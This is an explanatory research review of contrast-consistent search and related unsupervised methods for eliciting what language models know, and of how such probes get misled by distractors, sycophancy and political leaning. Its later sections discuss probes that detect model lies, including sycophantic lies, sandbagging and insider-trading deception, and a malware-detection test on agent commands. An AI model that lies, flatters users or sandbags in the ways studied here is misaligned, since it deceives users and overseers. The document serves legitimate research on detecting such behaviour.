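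The method also depends on the balance of labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that every dataset in the original experiments had equal numbers of each correct answer, and that CCS can fail when the numbers are unequal. Normalisation helps to explain why. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, and true and false texts lie at +1 and −1 along the truth direction. The average text ending in "Yes" then lies at 0.8. Subtracting this average moves the true texts to 0.2 and the false ones to −1.8, and reduces the variance along the truth direction from 1 to 0.36. This makes truth less prominent, so CCS can more easily find another feature instead.

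### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, average accuracy was:

| Method | Use of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that both answers are equally common | None | 67.2% |
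| CCS | To choose the sign | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | For training | 83.7% |

The gain averaged four points but varied between models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. CCS also cut the variation in accuracy between prompt wordings by about half.

To check that the probe wasn't just reading the model's upcoming answer, the researchers put absurd question-and-answer examples before each question. One stated that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This difference is suggestive, but most of the models hardly reacted to the examples. Correct examples also had much the same effect as absurd ones, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the text was unusual, not because the model was imitating false answers.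 The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. With decoder activations, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as that of the model's own answers.

In a clearer test, Burns and colleagues arranged the input to DeBERTa so that its output should contain little useful information, and CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy. Probes also transferred well between tasks. One trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it can't have learned a quirk of those reviews. These results show that CCS can recover information the model doesn't output, but not whether that information is about truth or human opinion. Burns lists this among the things the paper did not establish.

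### Does the consistency term matter?

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency term. They computed the first principal component of the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) across all pairs, the direction along which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that the consistency term may not be very important.

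The algebra of variance makes the similarity less surprising. Let X and Y be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when the two halves have opposite scores, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance therefore largely meets the CCS objective.

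Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because choosing the better sign turns an accuracy of 30% into 70%, and partly because the two halves of a pair are almost identical except for truth. If truth were the only difference between them, any direction not exactly at right angles to it would classify every question correctly once the sign was right. Burns replied that CCS reached about 95% where random probes did best, a fivefold reduction in errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Random probes are still the right baseline for CCS, because choosing the better sign makes 50% the lowest possible score.

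Roger also questioned whether models have only a few truth-like features. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and twenty probes in a row had similar accuracy. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered the accuracy of the next probe only from 92% to 91%. But different directions can carry the same information. If all true texts lie at (1, 1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, −1), each of the three coordinates separates them perfectly, so three probes at right angles would give identical answers. Burns made this objection, and another of Roger's experiments supports it: removing the single direction between the class means lowered the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression to about 50%. To show that there are many truth-like features, Roger would need probes that disagree about particular questions.

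His results on consistency are more damaging. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.2. On test questions, CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 because they rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. They were still accurate because they usually gave the right answer a higher score. So CCS can classify new questions well even when its outputs on them don't meet the condition that was supposed to identify truth.

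### Any yes-or-no property can minimise the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proved that the loss does not favour truth over other properties. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of the question, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. It could be whether the question has an odd number of letters. Now take a probe with

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

Substituting these values gives

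- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- the probe's answer: ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

Their first theorem is that the probe has the lowest possible loss and its answer to every question is *h*. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that properties other than truth also pass a negation test. The theorem shows that every yes-or-no property of the question passes the one used in contrast-consistent search.

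A second theorem covers imperfect probes, because real probes don't output exact zeros and ones. It shows that for any probe and any property, another probe reports that property with the same loss, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The new probe replaces p with 1 − p for both halves of a pair wherever the original probe's answer differs from the property. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The consistency term is 0.01 both times. The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it favors probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which stays at 0.01.

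The theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute any such property, or that training would find it. But on a small training set, a linear probe can generally produce any pattern of answers. For example, 600 questions with one prompt each give 600 differences between activations, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's activations. A probe fitted this way would fail on new questions unless the activations contained the property. Whether CCS finds truth or another property that the activations contain then depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, and there is no argument that any of these favours truth.

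### How a distracting word survives normalisation

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". It is not obvious how CCS could learn to detect the word. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that used only the word would give them the same score, which the consistency term penalises. A probe that used only the appended answer would give them opposite scores, but normalisation removes the information it needs.

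The probe can instead read the exclusive or of the two, which is 1 when either the text ends in "Banana" or the appended answer is "negative", but not both.

| End of the text | Answer is "positive" | Word is "Banana" | Exactly one of "Banana" and "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

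The last column has opposite values for the two halves of every pair, so it satisfies the consistency term. Its average is 0.5 for each appended answer, so subtracting the averages doesn't remove it. A probe that reads this column outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every "Banana" question and the reverse for every "Shed" question, as in the first theorem.

Stronger normalisation would not solve this, because truth has the same form. The completed text about a review is true when the appended answer matches the review's sentiment, so a procedure that removed every combination of the appended answer with some property of the question would remove truth as well.

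The approach used earlier for negation also shows which property wins. Let *t* be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and *d* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Let *g* be the truth direction and *v* the direction for the combination in the last column. After normalisation, the difference between the two halves of a pair is roughly

2(t·g + d·v)

Anything that depends only on the word cancels out. If *g* and *v* are at right angles and the words are random, the first principal component follows whichever of the two is longer. CCS can bring its loss close to zero along either direction with large enough weights, so the random starting point may determine the result.

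For this to happen, the model must represent the combination along some direction, which is odd because the combination means nothing. One possible reason is that representing two properties and their exclusive or (XOR) lets a model compute any yes-or-no function of the two in a single linear step.

### Random words at the end of a review

Farquhar and colleagues used T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and a larger DeepMind model (Chinchilla-70B). They compared CCS, principal components and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They trained each with 50 random seeds, and included untrained random probes as a floor and logistic regression trained on labels as a ceiling.

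With ordinary prompts, all three unlabelled methods classified film reviews well in Chinchilla. With the random words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the score a probe would get if it perfectly detected "Banana" instead. Principal components and k-means separated the two words very well. The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, split into two groups, and in many of them the probe identified the word with 100% accuracy.

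The results on DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, fit the equation above. Truth was the most prominent feature of Chinchilla's activations on this dataset, and the random word was second. Principal components and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS probes sometimes tracked truth and sometimes tracked the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the random words than the other models, but some of its CCS probes still learned them.

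### Alice's opinions

Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used more realistic text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added: "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." After each review, the prompt gave Alice's opinion, randomly chosen as positive or negative. It then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. In Chinchilla, the unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly, and the CCS runs no longer split into two groups. T5-11B gave similar results. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only with about five statements of Alice's opinion.

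The probes may have detected a character's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the probes may only have detected whether the appended word matched the word in Alice's opinion. The prompt also allows a third explanation, because if everyone always copies Alice, her answer is the most likely continuation of the text, and a probe that detects the model's expected output would track her answer too. Only the first explanation involves a simulated belief, but all three count against treating the probes as a measure of the review's sentiment.

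Another experiment removed the stated opinion. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. In the modified version, she got every topic right except companies, because she disliked capitalism and refused to say "Company". The model then saw a new text and two possible topics, with no hint of Alice's answer. Half of these new texts were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other half, so that a probe that followed Alice would get the company texts wrong.

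In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did this, while staying fairly accurate on other topics. But principal components and k-means mostly still gave the correct topic. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with both prompts. In T5-11B, the probes mainly separated companies from everything else, even when Alice answered correctly.

The wording also complicates the result. Each text ended by reporting which choice Alice made, and the prompt had warned that she would again avoid saying "Company". If the text is about a company, the prompt leads one to expect Alice to pick the other topic. A probe that tracked her choice could therefore classify the final sentence correctly and be wrong only about the question the researchers intended.

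| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" after film reviews | Probes follow the word, CCS only in some runs | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word |
| Alice states an opinion | Probes follow Alice | Probes follow Alice | Probes mostly follow Alice after five statements |
| Alice avoids saying "Company" | Almost half of CCS probes follow Alice | Probes mainly detect companies | Probes stay accurate |

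### Changes of prompt and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment with no added distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid popular myths, and the third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, both prompts with instructions made the probes more accurate, especially those based on principal components and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other two models, and probes on T5-11B were mostly at chance.

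Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. But the instructions may change what the model computes as well as what the probe finds. Burns and colleagues had listed as a limitation that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true, and Poulis and colleagues later found that an instruction to judge correctness changed the truth direction. Either way, a researcher without labels can't tell which prompt gives the better probe. Roger found a similar sensitivity in GPT-J, where adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, though probes eight layers earlier were less affected.

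Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS with those of principal components. Two methods with independent errors and accuracies of 90% and 80% would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of questions. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicted. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency term has little effect, and that future methods with different motivations may behave the same way. The inference about future methods is weak because CCS and principal components have more similar motivations than it seems. Both use the same normalised contrast pairs, and principal components also favour opposite scores. Two good probes of truth would also tend to fail on the same difficult questions, which would raise their agreement.

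Farquhar and colleagues offer the modified prompts as sanity checks for later methods. A researcher adds to the prompts a property that varies independently of the right answer, trains the probe, and measures how well it predicts both the truth and the added property. The second measurement is needed because low accuracy on the truth might only mean that the task is too hard, while high accuracy on the added property shows that the probe has learned that property instead. The test should also include random probes and many random seeds, because an average over seeds can hide two groups of probes that have learned different things.

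### Would stronger consistency conditions help?

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they test for more than negation. Powerful models can simulate other people's beliefs, and those beliefs satisfy many of the same conditions as the model's own. If representing common opinion helps a model predict text, representing the beliefs of particular political groups, cultures and famous people should help too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt Burns's claim that only a few candidates would remain.

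The two views conflict less than they seem to. Burns wrote about features that a model represents consistently, whatever the prompt. A model could represent thousands of viewpoints but use only two or three on a typical question. Alice's opinion became prominent because the prompt was about her. In that case, a plain prompt would leave fewer candidates, but the model's own belief might not be among them.

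One objection to the experiments is that the inserted features are artificial, as Farquhar and colleagues admit of "Banana" and "Shed". T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance also suggests that instruction training makes the right answer more prominent, and most models people now talk to have had it. But real data can contain patterns nobody has noticed, and a researcher without labels would get no warning that a probe had found one.

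Another reply is that stronger conditions could rule out the wrong features. A condition on statements joined by "and" would probably exclude "Banana", because if each joint statement gets its own random word, that word has no logical relation to the words attached to its parts. The condition would not exclude Alice's opinions if they are coherent. It might exclude the opinions of real people, which often conflict, but it might also exclude the model's own beliefs, which may conflict too. Farquhar and colleagues agree that better methods could avoid the most trivial distractions. Their prediction about simulated characters rests mainly on the argument about what would be useful for models to represent, since neither Alice experiment shows that a probe read her beliefs.

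Logistic regression, which is trained on labels, worked well throughout these experiments because the random words and opinions were independent of the labels. Farquhar and colleagues don't conclude that labelled probes are better in general, since these probes need accurate labels even for questions that only a superhuman model could answer.

Some proposed fixes for CCS keep the contrast pairs but process them differently. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) modifies the normalisation, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the loss and traces the failures of CCS to datasets that do not isolate a single contrasting feature. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares the correct option in a multiple-choice question with the wrong ones, and presents this as a safeguard against prominent features. But CCS also compares answers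 to the same question, and Alice's opinion differs between those answers as much as truth does. The protection more likely comes from the labels, which the newer method takes from questions that the model answers correctly when it is being honest.

The speaker in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the DeepMind results, suggests looking beyond consistency to the model's internal structure. If a model stored its own beliefs differently from those of the characters it simulates, researchers could look for that difference directly. None of these experiments tested whether models do this.

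## When sycophancy or political leaning is stronger than truth

Farquhar and colleagues added most of their distracting features to the data themselves, so their results didn't show how label-free methods would do on ordinary text. In 2025, a team mostly at Anthropic fine-tuned language models on labels the models had generated themselves, and the results were about as good as with correct labels. In 2026, a group with one author in common tested similar methods on data containing political leaning, toxicity or a professor's opinion. Most of the methods picked up these features instead of the right answer.

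### A label-free method that matched human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, and scores each candidate set as

U = α · Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The language model computes each label's probability from a prompt containing all the other examples and their labels. The sum is high if each label is easy to predict from the rest. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so the score goes down for every pair of labels that cannot both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same maths problem. The constant α sets the balance between the sum and this penalty. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a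 time.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels. They compared the accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on external labels, and with CCS probes:

| Task | External labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
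| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM did better than the ordinary annotators who provided the external labels for Alpaca. It also guessed correctly whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. ICM's results are not fully comparable with those of CCS, because ICM changed the whole model while CCS fitted only a linear probe.

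Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It finds the concept that the model most readily connects with the task, so it succeeds when that is also the concept the researchers want. That concept doesn't have to be truth, since people's opinions can be coherent too. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM labels for opinion surveys worked about eight percentage points better than equally accurate labels that were less coherent.

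*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines why ICM did so well. Much of ICM's success came from bootstrapping, in which a model's answers from one round become the labelled examples in the next round's prompt. Bootstrapping with a consistency check closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy when prompted with many correct labels. The researchers had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without labels would not have known when to stop.

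The TruthfulQA result is also weaker than it looks. The consistency check required answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels were the same. For the question about the largest European city that is not a seat of national government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg therefore had to be labelled all true or all false. A model that recognises one of them as wrong then labels the rest correctly without having to recognise that they are wrong too.

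Shrivastava and colleagues say that all these datasets were idealised in the same ways. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, no common feature more prominent than the right answer, and an objective answer to every question.

### A professor's answer to a maths problem

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, an overlapping group (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) built datasets without these advantages. They used Llama 3.1 models not trained as assistants, mainly the 8-billion-parameter one.

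In the first experiment, each prompt contained a GSM8K problem, one correct solution and one incorrect one. The prompt then claimed that the first response was more correct than the second, and the model or probe had to judge the claim. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random:

- For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right, the prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution.
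- For punctuation, the chosen solution had extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
- For tense, the chosen solution was in the past or future instead of the present.

They compared several methods that use no labels for the task: asking the model directly, bootstrapping, CCS, and taking the first principal component of the contrast pairs. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on Marks and Tegmark's labelled "larger than" sentences and applied it to the maths problems. Adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets had made little difference in early trials.

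The professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is the most prominent of the three features, which would fit the earlier finding that label-free methods follow the most prominent feature. But they infer each feature's prominence from how much it lowers accuracy. Measuring how much the activations vary along each feature's direction would test the explanation independently. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes can detect when a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure. This shows that activations carry information about sycophancy, but not that sycophancy is prominent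 in them, because a feature can separate two classes perfectly and still account for very little of the variation.

A professor's answer is also evidence, unlike an exclamation mark. Suppose that a model gives Response 1 a 70% chance of being correct, and that professors in its training text are right 90% of the time. If the professor agrees with Response 2, the chance that Response 1 is correct should fall to

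(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%

A probe that sides with the professor could then be reading the model's belief accurately. The belief would be unreliable only because this professor is right half the time, which the model can't know without labels. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can fail to recover the truth, but not that they fail to recover what the model believes. Either failure is a problem for someone who wants correct answers to hard questions.

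### Political statements and news comments

The next experiments used unmodified texts. The LIAR dataset consists of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. In the version Canavan and colleagues used, each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. One prompt contained the claim that the statement was factually correct, and the other that it was left-wing. If a method responds to the question, its output should match the correctness labels under the first prompt and the political labels under the second. The researchers ran the same test on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, using pairs of labels such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

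| Texts | What the prompt asks about | What most methods follow |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact statements | Political leaning | Political leaning |
| PolitiFact statements | Factual correctness | Political leaning |
| News comments | Toxicity | Toxicity |
| News comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, about as much as explicitness or more |

When the prompt asked for factual correctness, only combinations of many principal components tracked the facts at least as closely as political leaning. On the news comments, only the bootstrapping method did so.

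These results are stronger evidence than those from the inserted words. Farquhar and colleagues had to add "Banana" to the data and rely on the model to represent a meaningless combination of that word and the appended answer. Political leaning was already in the statements and is useful for a language model to represent. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found political perspective along roughly linear directions in activation space. The paired labels also provide the second measurement that Farquhar and colleagues had recommended, and the scores agreed better with political leaning than with truth. This happened even though the researchers had stated in the prompt what they wanted, which is the only tool available to someone without labels.

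The easy-to-hard probe's failure is surprising, because it learned from number comparisons and never searched for the most prominent feature in the political data. The equation from the previous section suggests how this could happen. The difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is again 2(t·g + d·v), with *t* and *g* for truth as before, but *d* and *v* now stand for the statement's leaning instead of the added word. Suppose *g* has length 1, *v* has length 4, and they are at right angles. If training on number comparisons gives a direction that is very slightly off, w = g + 0.1v, the score is

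(g + 0.1v) · 2(t·g + d·v) = 2(t + 1.6d)

The sign depends entirely on *d*, so the probe tracks leaning on every statement. It would still be perfectly accurate on numbers, where leaning does not vary. A very prominent feature can therefore determine a probe's output even if the probe was never trained on that feature.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the politicians' claims are correct, in which case it held little information about their truth for any method to find. Second, the model may have been more inclined to believe statements from one political side, since leaning influenced even the methods that simply read its answers. A probe that picked up this bias would be unreliable for checking facts, but it might still measure the model's beliefs accurately.

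### Unbalanced data and questions without a factual answer

Unbalanced training data should be a serious problem for methods based on contrast pairs, because normalisation then makes truth less prominent. In the previous section's example, the variance along the truth direction would fall from 1 to about 0.04 if 99% of the claims were correct, and to 0 if all or none were.

The results on GSM8K only partly fit this prediction. CCS and principal components did much worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as or better than usual when every solution was incorrect. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The model may have been unsure about many of the incorrect solutions. Its beliefs would then have varied even though the labels did not, and a probe could have learned from that variation.

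They also tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands written by AI agents, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling safe sequences from malicious ones. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could partly separate the two by recognising the weaker model's commands. This is a simpler explanation than a direction learned from "larger than" sentences being able to detect malware.

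For questions without a factual answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted very high or very low scores on the maths and middling scores on the opinions. Besides the AUROC on the maths, they measured relative confidence:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

*G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. Relative confidence is 100% if the maths scores are +1 and −1 and all the political scores are 0. It is 50% if the political scores are also +1 and −1 in equal numbers. It is close to zero if the probe only tells maths from politics, scoring one near +1 and the other near −1.

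With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no method without labels for the task reached 60% relative confidence. CCS mostly separated maths from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. This may reflect an opinion the model really holds, but a user who sees the same confident score for arithmetic and gun rights can't tell from the score that only the arithmetic is a matter of fact.

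### Three attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to use many probes instead of one. If political leaning is the most prominent direction, truth may be the third or twentieth most prominent. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or principal components. One version weighted the probes by consensus and reversed any that disagreed with the majority so far. But a majority of probes can track political leaning as easily as truth, so this weighting doesn't particularly favor truth.

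The other version gave more weight to probes that did well on the labelled number comparisons. Each weight was proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these easy comparisons counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. This resembles Burns's proposal to find a few truth-like features and use a little extra information to choose between them. Ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on the PolitiFact statements but still tracked toxicity on the news comments.

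Combined training also uses easy labels, fitting a single probe by minimising a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled questions and the supervised loss on the number comparisons. The unlabelled data is meant to identify the features that matter in the task, and the labels are meant to exclude the wrong ones. But the labels can exclude a feature only if it varies in the labelled data, and political leaning does not vary in number comparisons. Easy political statements with labels would be more useful, provided their truth was not correlated with their leaning. Canavan and colleagues found that combined training sometimes, but not reliably, beat the other methods.

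In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues had proposed a repair that needs no labels. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, cluster these averages, and normalise each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" texts, *d* is the same throughout it. If the correct answers are also balanced within that cluster, the average difference between the halves of a pair is 2d·v. Subtracting this average from each pair's difference, 2(t·g + d·v), leaves only 2t·g, the part that depends on truth.

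They repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, with these accuracies:

| Change to the prompt | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word at the end | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word at the end | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
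| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The method helps a great deal with random words, but it depends on the clusters not dividing the data by the right answer. Both halves of a pair contain the same film review, so their average can still reflect whether the review is positive, which determines which half is true. Laurito and colleagues argue that averaging removes this information, but they acknowledge that the assumption needs more study. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, normalisation would remove the information about truth along with the distraction. They also found that their method made no difference to how much accuracy depended on the prompt, and they do not claim that it separates a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

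Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or principal components when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with a professor's answer. The result may differ from the one with Alice because her opinion was always "positive" or "negative", which gives the texts two natural groups, while the professor's answer was a different number for each problem. For the right clusters to form, the model would have to represent which response the number matched, prominently enough to outweigh everything else that varies between maths problems.

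### Why such a failure would go unnoticed

In all these experiments, the researchers found the failure by comparing the scores with correct labels. They also used labels to choose the sign of each label-free probe that gave the higher AUROC, and to take activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Someone applying CCS to questions that no human can answer would have no correct labels to use in these ways.

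A probe that tracked political leaning instead of truth would otherwise look normal. Its CCS loss would be low, it would work just as well on new statements of the same kind, and another label-free method would probably give similar results. Checking it on statements that experts can verify might not reveal the problem either, if leaning matches truth in most of those statements but not in the ones they can't verify. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice, where the first sign of trouble might be a catastrophic failure.

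Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on labeled datasets that have the same difficulties as the intended use. These tests can rule out a method, but one that passes could still fail in use, because the real task may contain a prominent feature that nobody thought to include. Their evidence against existing methods is also incomplete, because they ran only the less compute-intensive bootstrapping, not ICM itself, and tested no method that fine-tunes the model.

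Where labels exist, researchers can design the training data so that a probe relying on an unwanted feature makes errors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to detect sycophantic replies, and 29% of its non-sycophantic examples agree with a user who is right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would get these wrong. Building such a dataset requires knowing which users are right. Even with labels, probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that transferred between four types of truth did not transfer to sycophantic lies.

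## One probe across several kinds of truth and lying

When a probe fails on a new kind of statement, the model may have no general representation of truth, or it may have one that the probe missed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that the probe missed it. Their probes trained on plain facts failed on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on every kind of truth and lying in their study worked on all of them. Other researchers had taken similar failures as evidence that models represent truth separately for each task.

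### The statements and the lies

Ying and colleagues distinguish five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

For each of the first four kinds, they used about 1,200 claims written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, half of them false. Some false claims contained "not", while others had a wrong number or name, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting negation. Each claim appeared as the model's reply to a user who had asked for a fact. For the ethical examples, which came from an existing dataset, the user described an action and the reply was "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

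"Truth" is a loose label for what such a probe detects. The sentence about Frodo carrying the ring to Mordor is literally false, so a probe that gives it a high score must be detecting something broader, such as whether a claim is correct by the standard that applies to it, or whether it is the usual thing to say.

To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and medicine, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its first answer for the user's, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest examples, the user favoured the model's first answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that only detected agreement could not tell the lies from the honest answers.

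For expectation-inverted lies, the user's message was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies. They also used three sets of lies from earlier work, about insider trading, deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging) and role-play.

### Transfer in Llama-3.3-70B

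The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation over the reply at layer 33. Ying and colleagues report these results:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | New examples of the same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
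| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| Every kind together | Each kind | About as high as the best single-kind probe |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth generally worked on the other four and on some of the lies from earlier work.

The 0.28 follows from the labels. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set learns to score true statements low, so if it learns anything about the difference between true and false, it will rank ordinary true statements below false ones.

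The expectation-inverted set is labelled so that a perfect probe of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect probe of what the user expects would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on plain facts had an AUROC of 0.55, which is close to neither. Asking the model to pretend apparently changed the activations so much that the probes could hardly separate true from false statements about the same sort of facts, even with their ranking reversed.

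The sycophancy result may be weaker evidence about probes than it seems. An expert's opinion is evidence, as the professor's answer was in the maths experiment, and Llama changed its answer more often when it was less confident. If the expert persuaded Llama, the new answer was not a lie, and a good belief probe should not have flagged it. Keeping only questions that Llama had first answered correctly made little difference, but the expert could have persuaded it to abandon a correct answer too.

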